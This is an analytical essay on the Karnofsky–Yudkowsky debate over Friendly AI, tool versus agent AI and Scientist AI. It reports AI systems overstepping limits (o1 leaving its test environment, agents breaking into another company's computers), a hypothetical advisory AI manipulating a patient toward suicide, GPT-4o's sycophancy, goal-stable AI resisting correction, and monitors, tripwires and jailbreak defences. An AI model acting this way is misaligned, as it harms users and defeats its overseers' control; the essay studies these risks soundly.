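Even a very dangerous launch may be better than waiting if waiting is more dangerous. The first reply in the Objection 1 thread was that not trying to build a Friendly AI almost certainly leads to an Unfriendly one, while trying has some chance of success.

Let *f* be the chance of catastrophe if the team launches its AGI. If it waits, let *r* be the chance that someone else launches a reckless AGI before a safer option is ready, and *u* the chance that the reckless AGI causes a catastrophe. Let *s* be the chance of catastrophe under the safer option, if it arrives in time. Launching lowers the risk when

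*f* < *ru* + (1 − *r*)*s*.

Suppose a reckless AGI is certain to be fatal and the safer option carries a 10% risk, so *u* is 1 and *s* is 0.1. The table compares two values of *f*, Karnofsky's 90% and a more optimistic 50%.

| Chance that someone else launches first (*r*) | Risk from waiting | Choice if *f* = 90% | Choice if *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | Wait | Wait |
| 50% | 55% | Wait | Launch |
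| 80% | 82% | Wait | Launch |
| 95% | 95.5% | Launch | Launch |

At Karnofsky's figure, launching makes sense only if *r* is above about 89%. SI's supporters had reasons to think *r* was high. Muehlhauser argued that even if the first six teams to build an AGI were careful, the seventh might not be, and that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce. But if seven rival teams each had an independent 20% chance of a reckless launch, *r* would be 79%, which is below the threshold. And if a reckless AGI were fatal only 85% of the time, and the safer option were no worse than that, fear of a reckless AGI could never justify a launch with a 90% risk, however likely the reckless AGI was.

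*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* raises the further difficulty that developers who ignore Friendliness are likely to finish before those who insist on proving it. If the careful team finishes first anyway, its rivals are probably further behind than expected, so it can wait with less risk.

The inequality is only as reliable as the team's estimate of *f*. In the thought experiment, SI's researchers believe their argument is airtight. They might put *f* at 1%, in which case they would launch even if nobody else was close to building an AGI. If the true figure is 90%, the proof has led cautious people to launch an AGI they would otherwise have held back. Friendliness theory could therefore raise the risk even if SI was not reckless.

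The inequality is also relevant to Muehlhauser's claim that this objection depends on the tool AI objection, and to Karnofsky's reply that SI might have overlooked other safe approaches.

Both were partly right. The objection requires some alternative, not necessarily tool AI, that has a low enough *s* and can arrive in time. Without one, a Friendly AI that fails 90% of the time is still better than an Unfriendly one that always fails.

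### Near misses

One version of the objection applies even if there is no safer alternative. The worst outcome considered so far is extinction, which an Unfriendly AGI would bring about anyway, but an AGI aimed almost correctly at human values might produce something worse. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, an early LessWrong post on the idea, argues that nearly Friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers made no attempt at friendliness. Its example is an AI that truly loves humanity, decides to put it down like an old, sick dog, and makes a virus that keeps people intensely happy until they die. That outcome is horrible, but hard to call worse than an ordinary extinction.

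A sign error is a clearer example. To avoid suffering, an AGI needs an accurate concept of suffering and a term in its utility function that counts suffering as bad. If a programmer gets the sign of that term wrong, the AGI will produce as much suffering as it can. An AGI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but its utility function has no term for suffering that a programmer could reverse by mistake.

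Muehlhauser took the possibility seriously. In the 2013 conversation, he said MIRI needed to learn, among other things, how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around Friendly ones in the space of possible designs, and how much extra effort it takes to get past them. He expected to find out by trying to design such systems, and gave this as a reason for technical research. Working on paper is fairly safe, but running one of the designs before these questions are answered would be dangerous.

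Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, calls these cases near misses. He has argued that in some of them, promoting your values more successfully makes the future worse by those values. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes a discussion of whether people whose main aim is to reduce suffering should focus on AGI safety.

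Whether trying to build a Friendly AI does harm on average depends partly on how bad a near miss would be. Suppose extinction is worth zero, a Friendly outcome is worth *V*, and a near miss is worth −*D*. If the attempt adds a chance *g* of the Friendly outcome and a chance *m* of the near miss, it is worth making when *gV* > *mD*. Karnofsky estimates that *g* is below 10%. If *g* is 10% and *m* is 1%, the attempt is worth making only if *D* is less than ten times *V*. If *D* is a hundred times *V*, *m* must be below 0.1% at the same *g*.

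Nobody in the dispute had a good estimate of *m*, and the Objection 1 thread contains more speculation than evidence about it. One participant believed that people aiming at Friendliness were more likely than other developers to produce an evil AI. Another answered that only a specific kind of failure would be worse than extinction, and asked for reasons to expect it. Yudkowsky thought that "most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly", so nearly all mistaken designs would end in plain extinction. But his claim is about designs in general, and people who aim at human values do not pick designs at random.

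The comparison with other developers also supports the argument less than it seems to. Ordinary companies want their products to please people, so they too will aim at human values and may narrowly miss. Only the extra near misses that SI's work causes therefore count against SI. A paperclip maker might also create suffering, by running simulations that contain suffering minds if these helped it make paperclips.

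SI's attempt to make goals stable could still make those extra cases worse. A participant in the thread suggested that an AI built to be Friendly would be more likely than a messier one to resist changes to its goals. SI wanted this stability for an AI with the right goals, but it would also preserve the mistake if the goals were slightly wrong. The near-miss argument is therefore a reason not to lock in an AGI's values before anyone can correct them. However, too little is known about *m* for the argument to show that research on Friendliness was harmful overall.

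### Yudkowsky's later pessimism

Ten years after the exchange, Yudkowsky sounded much closer to Karnofsky on the chances of a first attempt succeeding. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he argued that people can learn from weak AIs but must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AGI able to kill everyone. He thought an AGI that fully carried out humanity's values was far out of reach on that try, and he would have settled for one that performed a single decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

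This was only a partial concession, because Karnofsky's 90% applied to a world in which SI had finished its theory and 100 experts had approved it, while Yudkowsky was writing about a world without such a theory. He still thought the problem could be solved in principle, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence within months. That fits his 2012 remark about having two hundred years and free guesses, but he had since lost hope of getting anything like those conditions.

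MIRI and Karnofsky drew different conclusions about what to do. MIRI's *The Problem* calls extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development. Karnofsky became more hopeful that ordinary development could go well. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he found it encouraging that the most capable models of the time had learned mostly by predicting existing text, with very little training by reward and punishment, though he guessed that this would get worse. More recently, after joining Anthropic, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that safety work had once been frustrating and short of feedback but now offered many useful, concrete projects.

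If so, the feedback premise is weaker than it was in 2012, because researchers can now experiment on capable AIs and correct their mistakes. But Yudkowsky's point about changed conditions still applies. Experimenting on an AI that people can switch off helps with the first one they can't switch off only if the two behave alike in relevant ways.

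## Comparison with an existing alternative: AI that advises and does not act

In his second objection, Karnofsky proposed a safer alternative to the Friendly AI he had attacked in his first. His model was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the one that scores best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program gains nothing when a driver accepts its suggestion, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

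He described a tool and an agent as two programs that share their first instruction.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would make some quantity as high as possible, given the existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose either version of step 2, and Karnofsky believed nearly all modern software allowed this separation. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidate answers with their scores. He thought people should picture AGI this way by default.

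SI had discussed a similar idea called "oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions. But the oracles in those discussions had goals, so people would have to confine them or give them the goal of being helpful. Karnofsky's tool had no goals, though it might make an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first.

A tool would also supply the feedback that the Friendly AI plan lacked. Before building an agent, people could ask the tool what an agent with a given utility function would do. Karnofsky thought a tool-AGI might help so much that all earlier work on Friendliness theory would become irrelevant.

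Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Many people expected AGI to come from an AI that rewrites its own code, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answered that it could work from the data it had and report what else would be useful to collect. He added that programmers could drop human checks one at a time once they knew which were unnecessary.

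### Two claims in one objection

Karnofsky complained that SI assumed AGI would be an agent and hardly argued for that assumption. A Steve Omohundro paper that people often sent him defined AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, which settles the question without argument. Yudkowsky had once written that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, and it didn't explain why ordinary software works without goals.

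Karnofsky's charge that SI's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development conflates the claim that tools are safer than agents with the forecast that developers will build tools. He believed both and used ordinary software as evidence for both. But either could be true without the other, because the more popular design may not be the safer one.

The charge against SI depends on the claim that a tool is safer than a Friendly agent. If a tool is just as dangerous, SI did no harm by steering people from tools to Friendly agents. The charge requires only a weak version of the forecast, that some developer whom SI persuades to build a Friendly agent might otherwise have built a tool.

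How likely that has to be depends on the risks. Take Karnofsky's 90% as the risk from a Friendly agent, and suppose that a reckless agent is certain to cause a catastrophe and that a tool carries a 10% risk. As before, *q* is the chance that the developer would otherwise have chosen the safer plan, in this case a tool and not a reckless agent. Without SI, the risk in per cent is

10*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 − 90*q*.

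SI's persuasion raises the risk if the risk without it is below 90%, so *q* only has to exceed one in nine. Karnofsky's charge against SI could therefore hold even if he is wrong about most developers. If the risk from a Friendly agent is 50%, *q* has to exceed five in nine. If *q* is zero because everyone will build agents anyway, the charge fails however safe tools are.

### Whether advice is safer than action

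Yudkowsky attacked the safety claim in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that "show the user a plan" sounds simple only because it is in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky identified four tasks in this sketch that nobody knew how to program: working out what the user wants, modelling the world, finding good plans without checking every possible one, and explaining the result.

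He used the Rubik's Cube to show how difficult the planning part is. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but researchers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. An AI that plans better than people do would have to be able to do original computer science and write its own programs, which is much harder than scoring routes on a map.

Explaining the advice is also a problem. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AGI recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, people may not even be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Users would have to take such answers on trust, or the designers would have to make the AI prefer plans that people can understand. In the second case, the AI would be choosing its words by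 their predicted effect on the reader.

Viliam Bur, a LessWrong commenter, gave an example of what could follow. Someone asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The AI predicts how the person will react to each possible answer, and scores each answer by whether the disease would then be gone and how much that would cost. The figures for the two treatments here are invented.

| Answer | Predicted reaction | Chance the disease is gone | Cost |
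|---|---|---|---|
| Have this operation | Has the operation | 90% | $20,000 |
| Take these pills | Takes the pills | 60% | $300 |
| You will certainly die soon | Commits suicide | 100% | $0 |

The last answer scores highest on both criteria. It even passes an accuracy test, because the person who reads it does die soon. The AI has only displayed text. Yudkowsky added that if the designers score answers by how good the outcome is and ignore whether the person understands it, the AI may give a false answer that leads the person to whatever it scores as good.

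But the example does not work against the tool that Karnofsky described. Google Maps scores routes, and fixed code then draws the highest-scoring one on a map. The score never includes the map's effect on the driver. A medical tool built this way would score treatments, not statements such as "you will die soon". It might well rank suicide as the cheapest cure, but the patient would see that recommendation and refuse it.

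The disagreement is about whether fixed code could explain an AGI's plans. In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested a program that computes AIXI's best plan, prints it in readable form and answers questions about the plan's effects, but has no code for carrying it out. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many good results.

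Yudkowsky replied that AIXI cannot represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. Its formula scores the data that reach its sensors, and nobody had worked out how to make it score events in the outside world. Its internal models could also take any form, so there might be nothing readable to print.

A question such as "what will be the effect?" is also harder to answer than it looks, because every plan has countless effects and the program must select the ones people care about. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that people value music, its answer might omit this loss.

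Karnofsky granted that these problems sounded hard, but argued that programmers had solved similar ones many times. Google Maps, for example, doesn't reason as people do, yet its users understand its routes. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms and offered almost no way to see why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of seeing why, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

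The best argument on Yudkowsky's side seems to come from another commenter. Human designers worked out in advance that a line on a map is a good way to show a route. An AGI has to answer questions on any subject, so it has to work out for itself how to present each answer, and somebody has to tell it what makes a presentation useful. That brings back the risk in Bur's example.

Even Google Maps has effects that its display doesn't show. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow such programs that the advice changes the traffic. If each driver gets the route that is fastest for one car, traffic as a whole can slow down. He also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

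Yudkowsky did not rule out that human approval adds some safety. He had thought a good deal about how much it adds, but admitted that he hadn't got far in stating it precisely. He also accepted that an AI that never modifies itself avoids one set of problems. His reply is therefore compatible with a weaker claim, that advice is safer than action when the recipient can understand it and is free to reject it.

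### Who should choose between them

Yudkowsky also argued that Karnofsky had misunderstood what SI's specialists were for. A tool and an agent look different from outside, but both need a model of the world and some way to find the user within it. He compared the supposed difference in expertise to the difference between optimising sales for an orange company and for a banana company. If SI were building a tool, he would hire nearly the same team, with less emphasis on the mathematics of self-modification.

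For the same reason, he wanted specialists to choose the design. They would have to compare the risks of systems that modify themselves with those of systems that don't, and judge the benefit of passing plans through a person. Karnofsky evaluated charities for a living, and Yudkowsky expected him to see why a problem with many hidden difficulties deserves full-time attention.

This is a good defence of having specialists, but it answers the criticism only if those specialists would have been willing to choose the tool. SI said it sought to build a Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky was replying to an alternative that SI had not publicly examined.

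He thought this omission was excusable because SI could not discuss everyone's favourite answer. Tool AI had not been the obvious solution to pioneers such as John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with AIs, and Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity. One reader replied that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, two well-known AI researchers, both considered tool AI the most likely path.

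Yudkowsky's evidence about ordinary software was more damaging to Karnofsky's forecast. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without waiting for a person's approval. Most software acts this way, but people notice the software that advises them because they have to deal with it. He also said that nobody gets an AGI by making a route planner more and more general, because AI is a different kind of programming.

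In a later comment summing up the debate, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about how feasible, safe and useful tools would be, and that he saw no clear way to settle the matter while so many details of the technology were unknown. He took the points about shared skills and specialists as arguments that SI deserved support even if tools were the better approach. He accepted that SI could not answer every critic, but thought it should have anticipated the stronger criticisms. Whether the argument for tools was one of these depended, in his view, on how good you found it.

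### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern's essay, first published in 2016, argues that tools will lose to agents even if people would be safer with tools. The economic part of his case starts from the delay that a person adds. Suppose a person takes a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

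If a person and a machine each take half the time in a process and the machine becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster, and the person accounts for about 91% of the time that remains. Even an infinitely fast machine could only double the speed. The better the AI becomes, the more a company therefore gains by removing the person.

Gwern's chess example concerns quality as well as speed. In computer-assisted tournaments, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, games were increasingly won when a human made a mistake that the opponent's computer could exploit. He adds that customers usually want the result, not the advice. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and many would be happy not to do the driving.

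*Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post from 2014, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool AI would recommend. A user asks the AI for the best plan that uses the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. If the user refuses, they have to accept a plan that the AI scores lower.

Gwern also argues on technical grounds that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do what a tool does by only answering, so it should do at least as well if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Choosing what to try also helps a system learn. A robot arm trained on random movements may never grip anything, so it has no successes to learn from, while one that tries its best attempt so far can improve on it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to play like a professional by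 predicting moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

This part is a weaker argument against Karnofsky, because many of the things Gwern counts as actions, such as choosing which examples to learn from, don't affect the outside world. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times on simulated boards. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a person placed its stones for it. Developers can train a system by letting it act in a simulation and then use it only for advice.

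The economic argument is harder to answer. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the economic pressure to remain. Eric Drexler, who studies the future of technology, argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agents.

### What Karnofsky took back in 2016

Karnofsky later changed his mind, and in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) he explains that much of his confidence in 2012 came from the silence of experts. Few people with relevant credentials endorsed SI's views, so he assumed that computer scientists had a strong argument against them. His best guess was that the argument had to do with tools and agents. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive.

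Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues had no concrete reason for dismissing the risks; they weren't interested or feared looking unserious. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which made much the same case as SI, and Karnofsky was surprised by how well people received it. He saw no AI researcher respond to the book with anything like his distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts, which made him think the distinction was less likely to matter at all.

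His first technical reason was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He now thought this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. His second was deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units and seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but had thought each unlikely.

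Karnofsky thus largely gave up the forecast. He also weakened the safety claim, because he no longer thought people could generally look into a tool's reasoning. He wrote that the tool approach still had potential, but that he now saw a greater risk of its proving infeasible. He did not say that an AI that acts is as safe as one that only advises, or that an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would be safe to launch. His new respect for the general concern and for MIRI's improved management doesn't settle whether MIRI's original approach was dangerous.

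### From answering questions to doing the work

For a few years, language models made Karnofsky's forecast look better than he had come to expect. Companies trained them mainly to predict text, and most people used them by typing a question and deciding what to do with the answer. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion from April 2023, one participant was tempted to say that neither side had won the old dispute, and would have expected so much general ability to require agency. On a narrow reading, Karnofsky had argued only that AI need not be an agent, and the systems of 2023 seemed to support him. Another participant thought that development would lead by default to the kind of agent MIRI had feared, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building it.

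Turning a language model into an agent requires little more than a second program that runs the model's text as a command on a computer, returns the result to the model and repeats. Within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line. Karnofsky had pointed out that programmers can replace "carry out the action" with "show the action to the user", but the reverse change is just as easy.

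Companies later trained models for this kind of work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and customer demand. It also argues that developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training for effectiveness tends to produce more agent-like behaviour. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

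METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. These figures are the time a skilled person needs, and an AI may finish sooner. A 50% success rate is also well below what most employers would accept without checking the work.

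A participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* said the forecast of agents would be badly wrong if, after five more years, the most advanced systems were still little more than autocomplete and unable to take long series of actions without people. By 2026, systems had already advanced beyond that. Another participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, partly because single systems had become useful for many more things than the tool camp would have predicted. Gwern's economic argument has held up best. His technical argument has held up less well, because models acquired a great deal of general ability from predicting text before anyone made them into capable agents.

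The safety claim has proved more accurate than the forecast, but Karnofsky stated it too strongly. Systems that only advise can manipulate people without planning to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which is close to Yudkowsky's example of an AI scored by how happy the human is. But a system that can only display text cannot break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

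The main lesson for the charge against SI is that *q* now looks low. Companies had strong reasons of their own to build agents, and they didn't need SI's work on Friendly utility functions to do it. *q* may still have been above zero for the cautious developers SI most hoped to reach, but it is hard to argue that the world would have settled on tools if SI had not promoted agents.

### Scientist AI

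In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and colleagues made a more technical version of the earlier case for AI that doesn't act. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations without pursuing goals in it. Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by combining what all the theories imply. Its answers are probabilities that reflect any disagreement among the theories.

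For example, suppose an agent proposes to release a chemical. One theory has a 70% probability and gives the release a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory has a 30% probability and puts the chance of harm at 40%. The combined estimate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%.

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%. If the operators forbid any action with more than a 5% chance of serious harm, they would block the release based on the Scientist AI's estimate but allow it based on the simpler system's.

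Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, as well as to help researchers. The guardrail partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because a company could keep its agents and avoid most of the delay of human review by having a machine check each action. But this makes Scientist AI a safety device for agents that people have already chosen to use, which is a more modest role than Karnofsky gave to tools.

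The proposal also deals with part of Yudkowsky's objection. The developers would train the system to estimate what is true and would not reward it for what readers do in response. Bur's fatal answer would then have no advantage over a truthful one. A problem remains when an answer can make itself true. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, so either "it will fail" or "it will survive" can turn out to be accurate if published. One fix is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but that is often not what the user needs to know.

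Other difficulties carry over from 2012. Somebody still has to define "serious harm" for the guardrail, and can leave something out as easily as in a definition of Friendliness. If none of the theories behind the estimates includes the way an action will cause harm, the combined probability will be too low. The method also has to work on questions as hard as those that frontier agents raise, because a guardrail that understands less than the agent it checks will miss the most sophisticated dangers.

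Misuse is a further problem, as Karnofsky recognised in 2011. A system that honestly answers questions about how diseases spread would give a terrorist honest answers too. Its owner could also ask it repeatedly which action is most likely to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out each answer. The two programs together would then be an agent, and nothing in the design of the world model would prevent this. The people who control a Scientist AI would have to keep refusing to add the second program, even while their competitors profited from agents.

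## Comparison with approaches not yet invented

Karnofsky also argued that SI's approach could be dangerous even if tools were no safer than agents, because progress on AGI might later make a safer approach possible. Unlike his comparison of tool AI with Google Maps, this argument involves a design that doesn't exist and that critics therefore can't examine. It depends on the reasons for expecting such a design to appear in time.

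Karnofsky had given some of those reasons a year earlier. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn hopes for "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms, but admits he doesn't know how soon they will be needed. Karnofsky answers with his comparison to designing Facebook before the Internet, or even before the computer. An inventor who tried this in 1930 might have guessed correctly that people would enjoy sharing news and pictures with friends. But the inventor would have had to plan around telephones and the post, and almost nothing in the plan would have helped the students who built the site in 2004. They had web browsers, databases and cheap servers, and built the first version in weeks.

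The comparison leaves out the danger, because a bad early design for Facebook would have hurt nobody, and nobody was going to die if Facebook came late. Tallinn also warned against using technology's good record as an excuse for waiting. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that making a machine smarter makes it safer while it is dumb, but more dangerous once it is smart. If so, we can learn little from decades of helpful software about the last few years before AGI.

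### Karnofsky's third objection

Karnofsky argued in his third objection that SI's scenario was far more specific than it looked. His post and emails suggest at least four conditions that must all hold for Friendliness theory to matter:

- AGI arrives in a sudden jump, before narrower AI systems have transformed the world or the study of AI.
- Making an AGI intelligent and making it Friendly are separate jobs.
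- The theory fits the kind of AGI that developers actually build.
- Those developers use it.

If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold one time in 16, or about 6%.

Karnofsky doubted the sudden jump most. Computers already outdid people in a steadily growing number of fields. He expected that in any given field, including the study of intelligence, people working with computers would outdo unaided people before computers alone could. A team with such tools could quickly reproduce SI's results and go far beyond them. He imagined a "philosopher AI" that did only philosophy, at a superhuman level, and a social science AI that might show that Friendliness theory would barely affect what the builders of AGI did. He thought that if society can use a piece of knowledge only once it is able to build an AGI, some tool will almost certainly have produced that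 knowledge with less effort by then.

He doubted that intelligence and Friendliness were separate because programmers seemed to judge them together. As far as he knew, they could tell how intelligent Watson was only by checking its answers against those of a well-informed person, and they judged Apple's assistant Siri by how much it helped. By that standard, a harmful program would count as a stupid one. But testers can reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings and the model learned to flatter users.

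Tallinn objected that Karnofsky could not simply assume a better-equipped team, any more than he could assume an asteroid strike that afternoon. He wanted a plausible account of where the team would come from. He also thought SI's work might apply to several kinds of AGI, including a simulated human brain that people needed to control. Karnofsky conceded that anyone can restate a prediction as a long chain of conditions. A fair estimate therefore has to count the different ways a theory could prove useful, as well as the conditions for each. For example, if a theory could prove useful in two independent ways, each with a 6% chance, the combined chance is nearly 12%.

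Even if the third objection succeeds completely, it shows only that SI's theory was useless. SI would be dangerous in this comparison only if it launched an AGI, or persuaded someone else to, when waiting would have brought a safer method.

### When waiting is safer

Suppose a team can launch its AGI now, with a chance *a* of catastrophe. It can also wait *T* years for a better method that lowers the chance to *b*. In each year of the wait, there is a chance *h* that another developer causes a catastrophe first. The chance of getting through the wait is (1 − *h*)ᵀ, and the chance of also getting through the later launch is (1 − *h*)ᵀ(1 − *b*). Waiting is safer when

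1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ(1 − *b*) < *a*.

The earlier inequality for launching a Friendly AI works the same way but treats the whole wait as one period. In the table, *a* is 50% and *b* is 20%.

| Length of the wait | Total risk if *h* = 3% | Total risk if *h* = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 31% | 47% |
| 10 years | 41% | 65% |
| 20 years | 56% | 85% |

A ten-year wait is therefore safer than launching if other developers add 3% a year, but not if they add 8%. The two choices are equally safe at about 4.6%. If *a* is 90%, Karnofsky's estimate for a Friendly AI, the wait remains safer until *h* reaches about 19%.

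Tallinn's estimate of at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades allows a rough check. If the chance is exactly 10% and every such AGI would be fatal, waiting 20 years and then launching with the better method carries a total risk of 28%, compared with 50% for launching without the wait. Tallinn meant his 10% as a minimum, but waiting is still safer unless the chance of a catastrophe during the wait exceeds 37.5%.

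The formula oversimplifies waiting. Karnofsky expected progress on AGI to make the safer approach possible, but the same progress brings reckless developers closer to building their own AGI, so *b* may fall only while *h* rises. The formula also assumes that a successful launch ends the danger from everyone else, which SI's supporters expected of a Friendly AI. If the new AGI can't stop other developers, the team has to add the danger they pose after the launch to both sides of the comparison.

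### Does the charge prove too much?

Some undiscovered approach is always better than the best one available. If that made an approach dangerous, tool AI would have been dangerous too, and so would Bengio's Scientist AI. A surgeon in 1850 who refused to operate until antiseptics were discovered would have been right to make a patient with a harmless lump wait, but a patient with gangrene would have died. Karnofsky's charge therefore holds only if a better method is likely to arrive before the danger does and SI's plan would prevent people from using it, for instance by launching an AGI first.

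Waiting may also prevent better methods from being developed. If they come only from people who start early, and everyone waits, *b* never falls below *a*, and waiting ten years at *h* = 3% raises the risk from 50% to 63%. Even if the software industry was building better tools anyway, as Karnofsky could answer, somebody has to apply them to safety, and Tallinn had found that developers of narrow AI usually weren't thinking about safety. This is a good reason to train researchers and describe the problem early, even if their first theories turn out to be useless.

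Researchers can also abandon a research programme if they find a better approach, but the makers of an AGI that nobody can stop cannot change course after launch. If SI had spent ten years on Friendliness theory and then found something better, it would have lost money, researchers' time and perhaps some influence over other people's designs. The argument from uninvented approaches is therefore strong against SI's plan to launch a Friendly AI and much weaker against research that might support one.

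To make the charge testable, a critic in 2012 would have had to say what kind of method to expect, when to expect it, and what it would do better than SI's theory. For example, the critic might have forecast that by 2026 developers would control their most capable AIs with methods that drew nothing from Friendliness theory. Anyone could check that forecast, but it would be harder to check whether those methods made an AGI safer to launch, since nobody can repeat the launch to measure how often it ends in disaster.

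Karnofsky made one forecast about how AGI would arrive, and it turned out poorly. In his emails, he expected people to work out how the human mind makes predictions and then run the same procedure on better hardware. He found it hard to imagine an AI learning general intelligence by trial and error, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. Developers have since made most of their progress by training large networks whose reasoning they mostly can't follow. Karnofsky had also written that the most likely futures were ones nobody had thought of. The failure of his forecast fits that claim, but almost any surprise would have fit it too.

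### Methods that neither side foresaw

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems search the literature for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a useful picture of current alignment methods. To reduce power-seeking, the systems mostly used direct preference optimisation, in which the developer collects pairs of answers and adjusts the network to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. To reduce sycophancy, where a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief, they mostly trained the model on those of its own answers that did not give way.

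To defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, developers combined safety training with a more targeted method. Researchers had found that a language model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, a pattern of numbers that is stronger when the model refuses. Developers can change the model's behaviour by editing that pattern. Many companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called learning from human feedback.

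These methods all start with a network that has already learned a great deal from text and then adjust its behaviour. None of them requires anyone to write a utility function or prove that it is Friendly. Neither Karnofsky nor SI's defenders described anything like this in 2011 or 2012. Tallinn's tripwires come closest to something in use today, because developers now run programs that watch an AI's actions and flag suspicious ones. Karnofsky's guess that intelligence and good behaviour would develop together was partly right, since a model trained on human writing learns a lot about what people want, but companies still have to train it further to act on that knowledge.

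So far this supports the third objection more than the charge of danger. Developers found methods that made SI's early theory largely irrelevant to their work. People still dispute whether those methods would make an AGI safe, and MIRI thinks they would not.

### What became of MIRI's research

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, reviewed MIRI's work before deciding on a grant. MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months, all from its "Agent Foundations" programme, which sought a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. Four dealt with how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, and the fifth with how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Eight outside academics and several of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed the work, and Daniel Dewey, a member of its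 staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme.

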